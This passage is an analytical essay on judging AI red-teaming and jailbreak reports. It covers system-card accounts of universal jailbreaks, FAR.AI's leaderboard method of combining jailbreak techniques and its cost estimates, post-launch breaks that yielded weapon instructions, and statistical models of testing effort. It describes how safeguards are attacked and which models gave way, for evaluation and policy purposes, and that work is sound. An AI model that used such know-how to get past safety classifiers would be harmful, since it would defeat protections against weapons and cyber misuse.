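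Feedback helps attackers get past safeguards. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, and could read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer. Real attackers see neither, and they risk losing their accounts. Someone typing into a chat app also can't try thousands of variations in an afternoon, as a script can.

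Hours of testing therefore count for more or less depending on the testers' access. Finding nothing in 500 hours with live labels is better evidence for the safeguards than finding nothing in 500 hours in the ordinary app. If testers with live labels find a universal jailbreak in six hours, an outsider with the same skills would probably have needed longer.

It also matters which product the red team tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Many hours of such testing could still miss a jailbreak that works only when the model is using tools on a long task.

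### GPT-5.5: a six-hour jailbreak and an unchecked fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) devotes three paragraphs to attacks on the model's cyber safeguards. The first covers the AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak, which took six hours of expert effort to develop and worked even when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards were any better, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault.

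The other two paragraphs cover separate campaigns by outside experts. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". This leaves out any jailbreaks that OpenAI considered less severe, and seems to leave out the institute's six-hour jailbreak, which didn't come from these campaigns. So readers can't tell whether anyone reran that jailbreak on the safeguards that the public got.

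If someone had published a very similar jailbreak a week after launch, the fair target for blame would have been OpenAI's decision to launch before the institute had tested a working copy of the final safeguards. Blaming the institute's testers would have been unfair, because they had found such a jailbreak in six hours and reported it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of the testing why it didn't wait. It does deserve credit for disclosing the fault, which outsiders would probably never have heard about otherwise.

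OpenAI doesn't say how many outside experts took part, how long they worked, what access they had or how many jailbreaks they found. It's also unclear whether the six hours were one person's work or a whole team's, and whether live labels from the classifiers were available.

The account of the biology testing has the same gaps. OpenAI says that "sustained expert jailbreaking" got the model itself to fail, but that a classifier caught the important cases. How reassuring this is depends heavily on whether "sustained" means a weekend or three months.

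### GPT-5.6: 700,000 hours of computing and a warning

The GPT-5.6 card, published eleven weeks later, is much more informative. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is roughly a thousand of those chips running for a month.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in an early campaign and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

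The 0% applies only to that attack. OpenAI doesn't report how many other jailbreaks the search found, or whether it repeated the search against the strengthened safeguards before launch. An unknown share of the 700,000 hours therefore went into attacking weaker safeguards than the ones OpenAI released.

The card also confirms that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some of them let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The institute's testers had the same live labels as the private firms, plus the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce. OpenAI writes that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" these jailbreaks, a weaker claim than the one it makes about the four private firms, whose findings it says it had dealt with before launch. It also warns that "UK AISI expects further red teaming to surface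 similar jailbreaks."

Given that warning, the existence of another universal cyber jailbreak can't alone show that the testers missed something. OpenAI thinks such jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Its stated aim is to make finding one take an attacker "considerable time and effort". If ordinary users found one quickly, without the institute's privileges, that could be evidence that OpenAI had fallen short of its aim. But OpenAI gives no number, so "considerable" could mean a day or a year.

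The biggest gap in the card is its account of the human testing. The four firms had access for more than a month from 3 June, but that could mean anything from twenty hours of work to two thousand. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, how many rounds the institute ran or which of the three models the human testers attacked. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models should disclose, including the system tested, the methods and the resources available. By that standard, the card reports access and computing well but human effort poorly.

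Readers can also rely on the wrong number. The card's jailbreak-resistance chart, like the GPT-6 Astra results, comes from a test without the full production safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a difficult test set. OpenAI took these cases from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic data, so the figures don't directly measure how well the monitor detects an expert who is trying to evade it.

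### What has improved since 2024

Reporting used to be worse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Examples of harmful output were published for only three of the exercises, and complete costs for none. It was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Some testers were crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task, who tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce and may have left harder ones untested.

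Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They proposed questions for red teams to answer, which overlap heavily with the list above. A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) made much the same complaint as GovAI, that testers neglected the system around the model.

The GPT-5.6 card addresses some of these complaints. OpenAI attacked the model with its safeguards in place. The card describes the testers' special access, gives an attack's success rate before and after a fix, and reports that a government body repeatedly succeeded in attacking the product.

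There is still no common standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but it explicitly excludes red teaming and other tests of safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a reporting framework based on a review of 52 papers, but it deliberately requires only information that evaluators have already published, because extra work has put people off earlier reporting tools. This is a sensible way to get a form adopted, but it doesn't help with red teaming, where nobody has published most of the missing facts.

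### Should developers publish the scope?

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of their red teaming. A full account of a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook", in the words of *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED). Even disclosing the scope of the tests can help attackers, who have a reason to try Portuguese if they learn that a developer tested only in English. Contracts can also prevent disclosure, because a red-teaming firm makes its living from its methods and may insist that its client keep them confidential. Developers also have an awkward incentive to keep quiet, since one that publishes its failures may get worse headlines than a rival that doesn't.

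But most of the danger comes from describing how attacks work, and readers don't need that to judge the scope of the testing. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that eight people worked for 900 hours and found ten flaws. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues similarly considered costs relatively safe to publish. Together, the two OpenAI cards and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 already disclose most of the items on the list for at least one group of testers.

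A contract with an outside red-teaming firm doesn't fully excuse a developer for withholding details of the testing. The developer negotiates the contract before testing starts, and can reserve the right to publish the hours spent, the number of testers and the access they had, while keeping the firm's methods secret.

Gaps in the testing are harder to disclose safely. The 2024 review recommended that reports identify significant risks the testers knowingly left out, so that customers can see whether the testing covered their own uses, but attackers could read the same list. This hardly matters for obvious gaps, such as untested languages, since anyone serious about breaking a model will try those anyway. If a gap is dangerous and hard to guess, the developer can close it before publishing or disclose it only to a government institute.

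ISED suggests giving the public enough to understand the results, trusted bodies more sensitive material under controls, and the developer the vulnerabilities themselves. The AI Security Institute also sees value in developers posting a redacted version of their case for relying on their safeguards, and has published a template of questions to help them write it.

Readers also need to know who did the redacting. Stan Ventures, in a secondhand account of OpenAI's policy, reports that the company reviews outside testers' drafts only to remove proprietary or risky information, and that the testers' pay doesn't depend on the results. That would be reasonable, but a developer could stretch "proprietary" to cover the number of hours spent testing. A card should at least disclose what kinds of information the developer removed and whether the testers agreed.

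### A disclosure form, filled in

All of this fits on one page. The form below is for Tern 2, an imaginary model from an imaginary developer called Marlow.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Final Tern 2 model with version 7 of the safeguards. The public got version 9. |
| Harms and languages | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, in English. Nobody tested fraud. |
| Instructions | 20 forbidden tasks for each harm. Testers chose their own methods. |
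| Testers | Cyber: eight professional jailbreakers, five with hacking experience. Biology: three biologists, none with jailbreaking experience. |
| Hours and attempts by hand | Cyber: 900 hours, 30,000 attempts. Biology: 60 hours, 1,500 attempts. |
| Access | Chat app and programming interface, with unlimited retries, no bans and live classifier labels. No access to the coding agent. |
| Automation | One attacking model, which made 200,000 attempts on the cyber tasks only. |
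| Definition of success | A specialist judged the answer correct and complete. A universal jailbreak had to work on at least 15 of the 20 tasks. |
| Flaws found | Cyber: one universal jailbreak, after 310 hours, and nine narrow ones. Biology: none. |
| Fixes and retests | Marlow fixed all ten in version 8. The same testers reran them, then spent another 80 hours looking for variants and found none. |
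| Changes after testing | Version 9 made the cyber classifier less sensitive, to reduce false alarms. Marlow reran the ten old attacks, but nobody looked for new ones. |
| Control over publication | Marlow removed descriptions of methods. The testers confirmed the numbers. |

Three weeks after launch, hobbyists post a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Marlow lets the original testers try it on both versions of the safeguards, and it works on version 9 but fails on version 8. The red team couldn't have found this jailbreak, because it never had access to version 9. Marlow was at fault for making a classifier less sensitive and releasing version 9 without a new search for jailbreaks. If the jailbreak had also worked on version 8, the testers would have missed it, and it would make sense to compare their 980 hours with the time the hobbyists spent.

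A graduate student then reports a universal jailbreak for biology. It works in English, in the chat app, on every version since 7, so it was within the scope of the test. The testers had every advantage in access, but they were three people with no jailbreaking experience who spent only 60 hours looking. This jailbreak does count against the testing. A careful reader could have seen on launch day that "none" in the biology entry offered little reassurance, because the testers' inexperience was also disclosed.

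The last break gets the coding agent to write and send fraudulent invoices in Portuguese. The testers didn't cover that harm, that language or that product, so the break isn't evidence about how well they tested. Whether Marlow should have had someone test for fraud depends on how much more Tern 2 helps a fraudster than the tools already available. If Marlow had announced at launch that Tern 2 was "secure against misuse", the form would have shown that the claim was too broad, even before anyone sent a fraudulent invoice.

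## How often well-tested models are broken anyway

Even a real, serious break within the scope of the red team's work can be weak evidence of how well the team did its job. The strength of the evidence depends partly on the base rate, which is how often outsiders break released models, regardless of how well they were tested. A break is weaker evidence of poor testing if outsiders break nine in ten carefully tested models within a month than if they break one in ten.

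Nobody has properly measured how often well-tested models are jailbroken anyway. The best evidence comes from a government institute that has spent years attacking models, and from a nonprofit that tried the same attacks on several models. Claims published just after a launch get more attention but are usually weaker evidence.

### The AI Security Institute's record

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that in two years of work, the AI Security Institute's highly skilled team had found universal jailbreaks for every model it had tried. According to the institute, the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

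The effort required varied widely, though. The 40-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from two models that the institute tried to jailbreak into helping with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

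Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and two models are too few to establish a trend. He also said that the institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the second model faced better attacks than the first, the 40-fold figure understates how much stronger its safeguards were.

The type of harm made almost as much difference. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied by developer, with some of the latest models taking 30 minutes and others five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were much easier to jailbreak, because an attacker can remove their safeguards.

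More capable models were not much harder to break. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the money and effort developers spent on particular defences, such as classifiers for biology.

Davies thinks this unevenness is why the public evidence is confusing. A developer can truthfully report in its system card that a model is hard to jailbreak for the harms the developer worked hardest to prevent. People then post toxic output within hours of launch, because they asked for something the developer had guarded against less.

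The UK AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison of how long experts take to jailbreak different models, and it has reported its 2026 results one model at a time. The universal jailbreaks it found for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were for cyberattacks, so comparing them with the seven hours for biology wouldn't show whether safeguards have improved since.

### Breaks reported soon after release

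OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A company spokesperson said the model had undergone about 5,000 hours of red teaming, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Within a day of the release, at least three groups said they had jailbroken it. Two security firms got it to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail, NeuralTrust in three messages and Tenable in four.

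The answers that GPT-5 gave within seven messages, despite five thousand hours of testing, were of very little use to attackers, because a Molotov cocktail is a crude weapon that people have made for generations without AI. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests safeguards, had already worked with OpenAI on GPT-5. It reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the model's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. The two firms' results are consistent with that finding, since they show only that GPT-5 can sometimes help someone make a weapon.

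The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and scored it 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. Adding basic safety instructions raised the scores to 43.4% and 57.1%. SPLX also scored "business alignment", which has little to do with whether a model gives dangerous help. Scores like these may help a company choose a model for its own product, but they don't show how serious any one jailbreak was.

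The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 is far more alarming and has less support. Five days after the model's release in February 2026, the Seoul firm AIM Intelligence announced that it had got past the safeguards in 30 minutes and obtained instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus, according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions*. The article cites no outside expert who had read the instructions and says that Anthropic had not responded publicly. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks barely reduced this model's abilities, so the instructions could be correct, but that finding doesn't show that they are.

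Given the institute's record, a developer that waited until no expert could jailbreak its model would never release anything. Intelligibberish concludes that either Anthropic's red team missed the method or the team found it and Anthropic "shipped anyway", but even if that is right, neither would prove much. The important questions are how much the method unlocks and what other safeguards an attacker would face, and the article covers neither.

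The best-documented case is SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for it in the week of 13 July 2026. Two weeks earlier, the newest public version was still Grok 4.3, so Grok 4.5 had been public for less than three weeks.

| Model | Time since release | What the attackers reported | Likely severity | Independently confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Within a day | Molotov cocktail instructions | Low | Partly. Two firms separately got the same thing, but no neutral party is known to have checked. |
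| GPT-5 | Within a day | Low scores across 1,000 attack scenarios | Unclear | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 days | Instructions for sarin and smallpox | Very high if correct | No |
| Grok 4.5 | Under 3 weeks | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber harms | High | FAR.AI is independent of SpaceXAI and published its method. No second team is known to have repeated the test. |

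This table can't give a base rate, because it includes only models with publicised jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 may not belong in it, since FAR.AI's results don't show how much testing SpaceXAI did before release.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard: the same attacks on every model

News reports are a poor way to compare models because different people attack each one, with different skills and aims. FAR.AI avoided this problem by running the same attacks on each model it tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

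They started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public papers, code and forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details.

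| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,000) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,000) |

Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the combinations the expert chose, the rates were 77% and 46%. An attacker with some experience would therefore find these two models much easier to jailbreak than the dollar figures suggest.

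Newer versions weren't always harder to jailbreak. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks those attacks produced. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower figure of $24 for cyberattacks alone. These averages understate the cost of finding a distinct jailbreak, because ten slight variations on one idea count as ten jailbreaks.

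Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate that discounts near-duplicates. It assumes that the attacker tries one combination at a time, screens it cheaply, and then spends more to confirm that it works reliably. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model.

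The figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This chance drops below 5% once p is above about 0.3%, so after 1,000 failures we can be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in 1,000 work. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to estimate the least an attacker would have to spend, assuming that some combination works.

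The announcement compares $58 with $14,000, a gap of more than 200-fold, but those numbers come from different calculations. When the careful estimate is used for both, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the strongest models is still at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain. The models also ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

None of these figures includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

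#### How far to trust the zeros

When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks for biology is less reassuring than finding none for cyberattacks, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

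Two other pieces of evidence support the graders' favourable results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff read 200 randomly chosen answers from two related models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI also ran its first round against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, and against the two weaker models at a high one. Models tend to be easier to jailbreak at the medium setting.

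The bigger limitation is that FAR.AI used fixed prompts and scripted follow-ups. It left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. It also tested the models only in conversation, without tools or long tasks. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results measure how often safeguards failed but not how much an attacker would gain.

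FAR.AI has worked for OpenAI as a tester, and an OpenAI model comes joint first in its results. The gap is too large for a little favouritism to explain, and FAR.AI offers its unredacted results to governments and established security researchers who want to check them.

### Why failing a minimum standard says more than passing it

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these common attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use.

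Passing the Minimal Standard is necessary for a model to count as well defended, but it isn't sufficient. A model that fails is vulnerable to low-effort attacks that other developers have managed to stop. Passing shows only that the model resisted one collection of fixed prompts, and an expert who adapts their attacks may still break it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but the AI Security Institute had already found one for cyberattacks in six hours.

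Failing the standard is also evidence about the developer's testing. The argument that either the red team missed a jailbreak or the developer released the model anyway is much stronger for Grok 4.5 than for Opus 4.6, where it depended on one unconfirmed claim. A tester trying random combinations of common techniques on Grok 4.5 would have had about an 80% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 25 tries. Either SpaceXAI's testing didn't include attacks like these, or the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

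SpaceXAI could still have a defence if it had good evidence that Grok 4.5 was too weak to help anyone cause serious harm. FAR.AI didn't test that. But a developer relying on this defence should have published the evidence at launch.

### Which breaks to count

The base rate of broken models depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of cases someone counts. "Every model gets broken" and "some models hold up well" can both be true, because the people saying them may be counting different things. For Opus 4.8, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, while 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks of all kinds.

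The broadest class is any successful jailbreak, however trivial. With enough attempts, nearly every model ends up in it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons misuse. In reports from November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

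1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for one attempt. After 50 attempts, this comes to 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. After 500, it is over 99.9% for both. One model is four times as easy to get past as the other, but anyone who asks only whether a jailbreak exists will soon get the same answer for both.

Narrower classes give very different rates.

| What counts as a break | How many models had one |
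|---|---|
| Any jailbreak | Nearly all, given enough attempts |
| A universal jailbreak found by the AI Security Institute's experts | All those tested up to late 2025 |
| A universal jailbreak found with FAR.AI's fixed attacks | 3 of 7 model versions |
| A universal jailbreak that cost FAR.AI under $300 on average | 2 of the 4 main models |
| A universal jailbreak for biology, found with FAR.AI's fixed attacks | None of the 4 main models |
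| A jailbreak that led to serious harm | Unknown |

The last row would matter most to the public, but nobody can fill it in. Timm and colleagues list cases in which bombers, terrorist groups and state hackers used AI models. But some misuse needs no jailbreak, because a model will answer many of the questions a criminal asks, and someone who does use a jailbreak for a crime is unlikely to disclose it.

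A jailbreak is best compared with the ones most like it. If a hobbyist gets a new model to explain how to pick a lock, the comparison is with jailbreaks of any kind, which other developers' models have too. A student with $60 and a public toolkit who gets the model to answer most questions about nerve agents has found a cheap universal jailbreak. FAR.AI could find none of these in two of the four leading models, so this break is a much worse sign.

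People with a stake in the answer can choose a comparison class that favors them. A developer will want to compare the jailbreak of its model with all jailbreaks, since its rivals' models have been jailbroken too. A critic may prefer a class such as "universal cyber jailbreaks found by one person within four days of launch", which is so narrow that it may contain only the case in question. A fair class is broad enough to include several other models and is defined only by features that affect how hard or how dangerous the jailbreak was, such as the harm, the resources the attack took and the attacker's access.

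### What the data leave out

No complete record of jailbreaks exists. In August 2026, AI Frontiers complained that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell developers about the jailbreaks they find. Some probably tell no one, and others only post a screenshot. Jailbreaks that criminals keep for themselves also go unrecorded.

A register would also need a common way to rate the jailbreaks it lists. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed one, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), which uses much the same criteria as Anthropic's draft scale. If developers adopt it, people could stop counting a jailbreak that produces Molotov cocktail instructions the same as one that produces a smallpox protocol.

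0DIN's count of 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before testing was finished. Comparing it with the 91 for Opus 4.8 therefore somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

Popularity also distorts the counts. Suppose a little-known model is jailbroken once in every 10,000 attempts, and 1,000 people try once each. There is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If a popular model is jailbroken only once in every million attempts, but people make ten million attempts, it will probably be jailbroken about ten times. The popular model will have a far worse record in the news even though it is a hundred times harder to jailbreak.

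## Comparing the testers' effort with the attackers'

If 20 testers find nothing in a month and 50,000 users find a jailbreak over a weekend, the users may have succeeded only because they spent far more time trying. A fair comparison starts with attacker-hours, the total time everyone spends attacking a model, including those who fail. It also has to account for differences in skill, tools and access, since one person can do in an hour what takes another a hundred.

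### Why attackers need fewer hours than testers

An attacker has to find only one flaw, but a tester who wants to stop that attacker has to find the same flaw first, among all the others. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrates this with two invented characters. Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computer, and Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while Brian has 10 million.

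With a million bugs at one per billion hours each, somebody testing the software will hit a bug of some kind about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. The chance that Brian has found that particular bug by then is

1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%

Brian will have found about 10,000 bugs in total, and 99 times out of 100 Paddy's won't be one of them.

Anderson instead reported that Brian would find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high for the inputs he gave, and would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours. This error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is. He wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. With Anderson's inputs, Brian has less than a 10% chance of finding it even after ten years. For a 90% chance, Brian would need about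 2.3 billion hours, over two million times as many as Paddy spent.

This requires a huge number of flaws, each very hard to find. In every row of the table below, Paddy finds about one flaw in 1,000 hours, and Brian has 10 million hours.

| Number of flaws | Average time to find a particular one | Chance that Brian has already found Paddy's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 million hours | 10% |
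| 10,000 | 10 million hours | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | Over 99.9% |

Ordinary software can be close to the top of the table. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, or roughly 44 million hours. Nobody has counted the flaws in an AI model's safeguards. There may be far fewer flaws than working prompts, since many jailbreaks are near-duplicates, but that is a guess.

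Anderson considered three possibilities that might help the defender, Brian. First, only 1% of the bugs might matter for security, but the attacker, Paddy, would then need 100 volunteers to help him, which is still far less effort than Brian needs. Second, one fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of them were the same kind of memory error. Third, the part that has to be secure might be made small enough to search completely.

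The second seems the most promising for AI safeguards. In Anthropic's older design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. This made whole families of disguise harder to use, whereas patching individual prompts would have stopped them one at a time. It also used about 50% more computing power, until later redesigns reduced the amount needed.

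### What clean hours predict

If people find universal jailbreaks in a model at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that testers find none in h hours is e^(−λh). When testers find none, the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/h, by the same rule as for FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations. The same rule is used in medicine for complications that nobody has seen yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

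After 1,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as one every 333 hours. At that rate, the public would find about 30 in 10,000 hours of attacking the model.

That is close to the worst case, and people who want a forecast shouldn't use it as one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing the upper limit in order to be cautious can backfire once the number goes into further predictions. A forecast has to average over all the rates that fit the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini did this for safety-critical software, using a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely before testing starts. After h clean hours, the weight on each rate becomes h·e^(−λh). Multiplying this by the chance of getting through H more hours at that rate, and adding up over all rates, gives

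P(no find in H more hours) = ∫ e^(−λH) · h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + H)

By this result, a system that has lasted 1,000 hours of testing without a break has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If the public then spends 10,000 hours attacking it, its chance of surviving is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. For a 90% chance of surviving those 10,000 hours, the system would need to have lasted 90,000 hours of testing without a break, which is about a year's full-time work for 45 people.

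Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior "rather unrealistic". Another standard prior gives more weight to low rates, in proportion to 1/√λ, and the chance of survival is then the square root of h/(h + H). With this prior, the chance of a break within 10,000 public hours after 1,000 clean hours is 70% instead of 91%, and about 43,000 clean hours are enough for 90% survival. I wouldn't argue strongly for either prior, but under both a break is likely after only 1,000 clean hours.

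A developer can legitimately count it as evidence that earlier versions of the same safeguards held up well. If that record counts as b extra clean hours, the chance of survival becomes (b + h)/(b + h + H), so a record equivalent to 9,000 hours would raise the 9% to 50%. But the developer would have to justify the 9,000. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an engineer concludes, after only 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million. To reach that conclusion, the engineer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

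#### Fixing a flaw restarts the clock

The formula applies to hours of testing without a jailbreak since the last change. When a tester finds a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, the earlier hours can't simply be added to the later ones, because the fix might not work fully or might create a new vulnerability. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the system for a long time afterwards without trouble.

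Testers at Marlow, the imaginary developer, spent 900 hours on cyberattacks and found a universal jailbreak. After Marlow fixed it, they searched for another 80 hours and found no other. A press release would probably mention 980 hours, but only the last 80 were spent on the fixed version. If hobbyists then spend 2,000 hours attacking that version, it has about a 4% chance of surviving. Even counting all 980 hours as clean, which is far too generous, the chance is only 33%.

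Later hours of testing also tend to achieve less than earlier ones, since testers usually find the easiest flaws first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that engineers debugged as they tested it. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's total running time in testing grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. The expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

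### Where the forecast goes wrong

The formula counts an hour of a tester's time the same as an hour of a member of the public's. Most people who try to jailbreak a new model are amateurs who paste in something they saw online and give up after ten minutes, so 10,000 public hours may be worth only a few hundred hours of a professional's time. But the public also includes a few people who are better than anyone the developer hired, and it takes only one of them to find a jailbreak.

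It also treats attempts as independent. If 100 testers each spend ten hours trying the same well-known tricks, the evidence they produce is closer to ten hours' worth than 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make an assessor dangerously overconfident. A clean record might only mean that every test was easy, and according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor needs other evidence to rule that out. For a red team, this could be a log showing that the testers tried many different kinds of attack, or evidence that they had recently broken a comparable model.

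Among attackers, dependence usually works against the developer, because they build on each other's half-working prompts.

The last assumption is that nothing changes after the test. But the developer adjusts its classifiers, adds tools to the model and launches it in new products, any of which can create a new vulnerability. It also patches flaws and bans accounts, which makes jailbreaks harder for the public to find than the formula implies. And attackers get better tools over time, so the rate of jailbreaks can rise even if the developer changes nothing.

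These errors bias the estimate in different directions, and nobody knows their sizes. The formula can show that a few hundred or a few thousand hours of testing without a break don't justify a promise about tens of thousands of hours of public attacks. I wouldn't use it to distinguish an 85% chance of a break from a 95% chance.

### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has come closest to running an experiment that compares testers' effort with attackers'. It offered money for universal jailbreaks of several versions of its classifiers and opened one version to the public.

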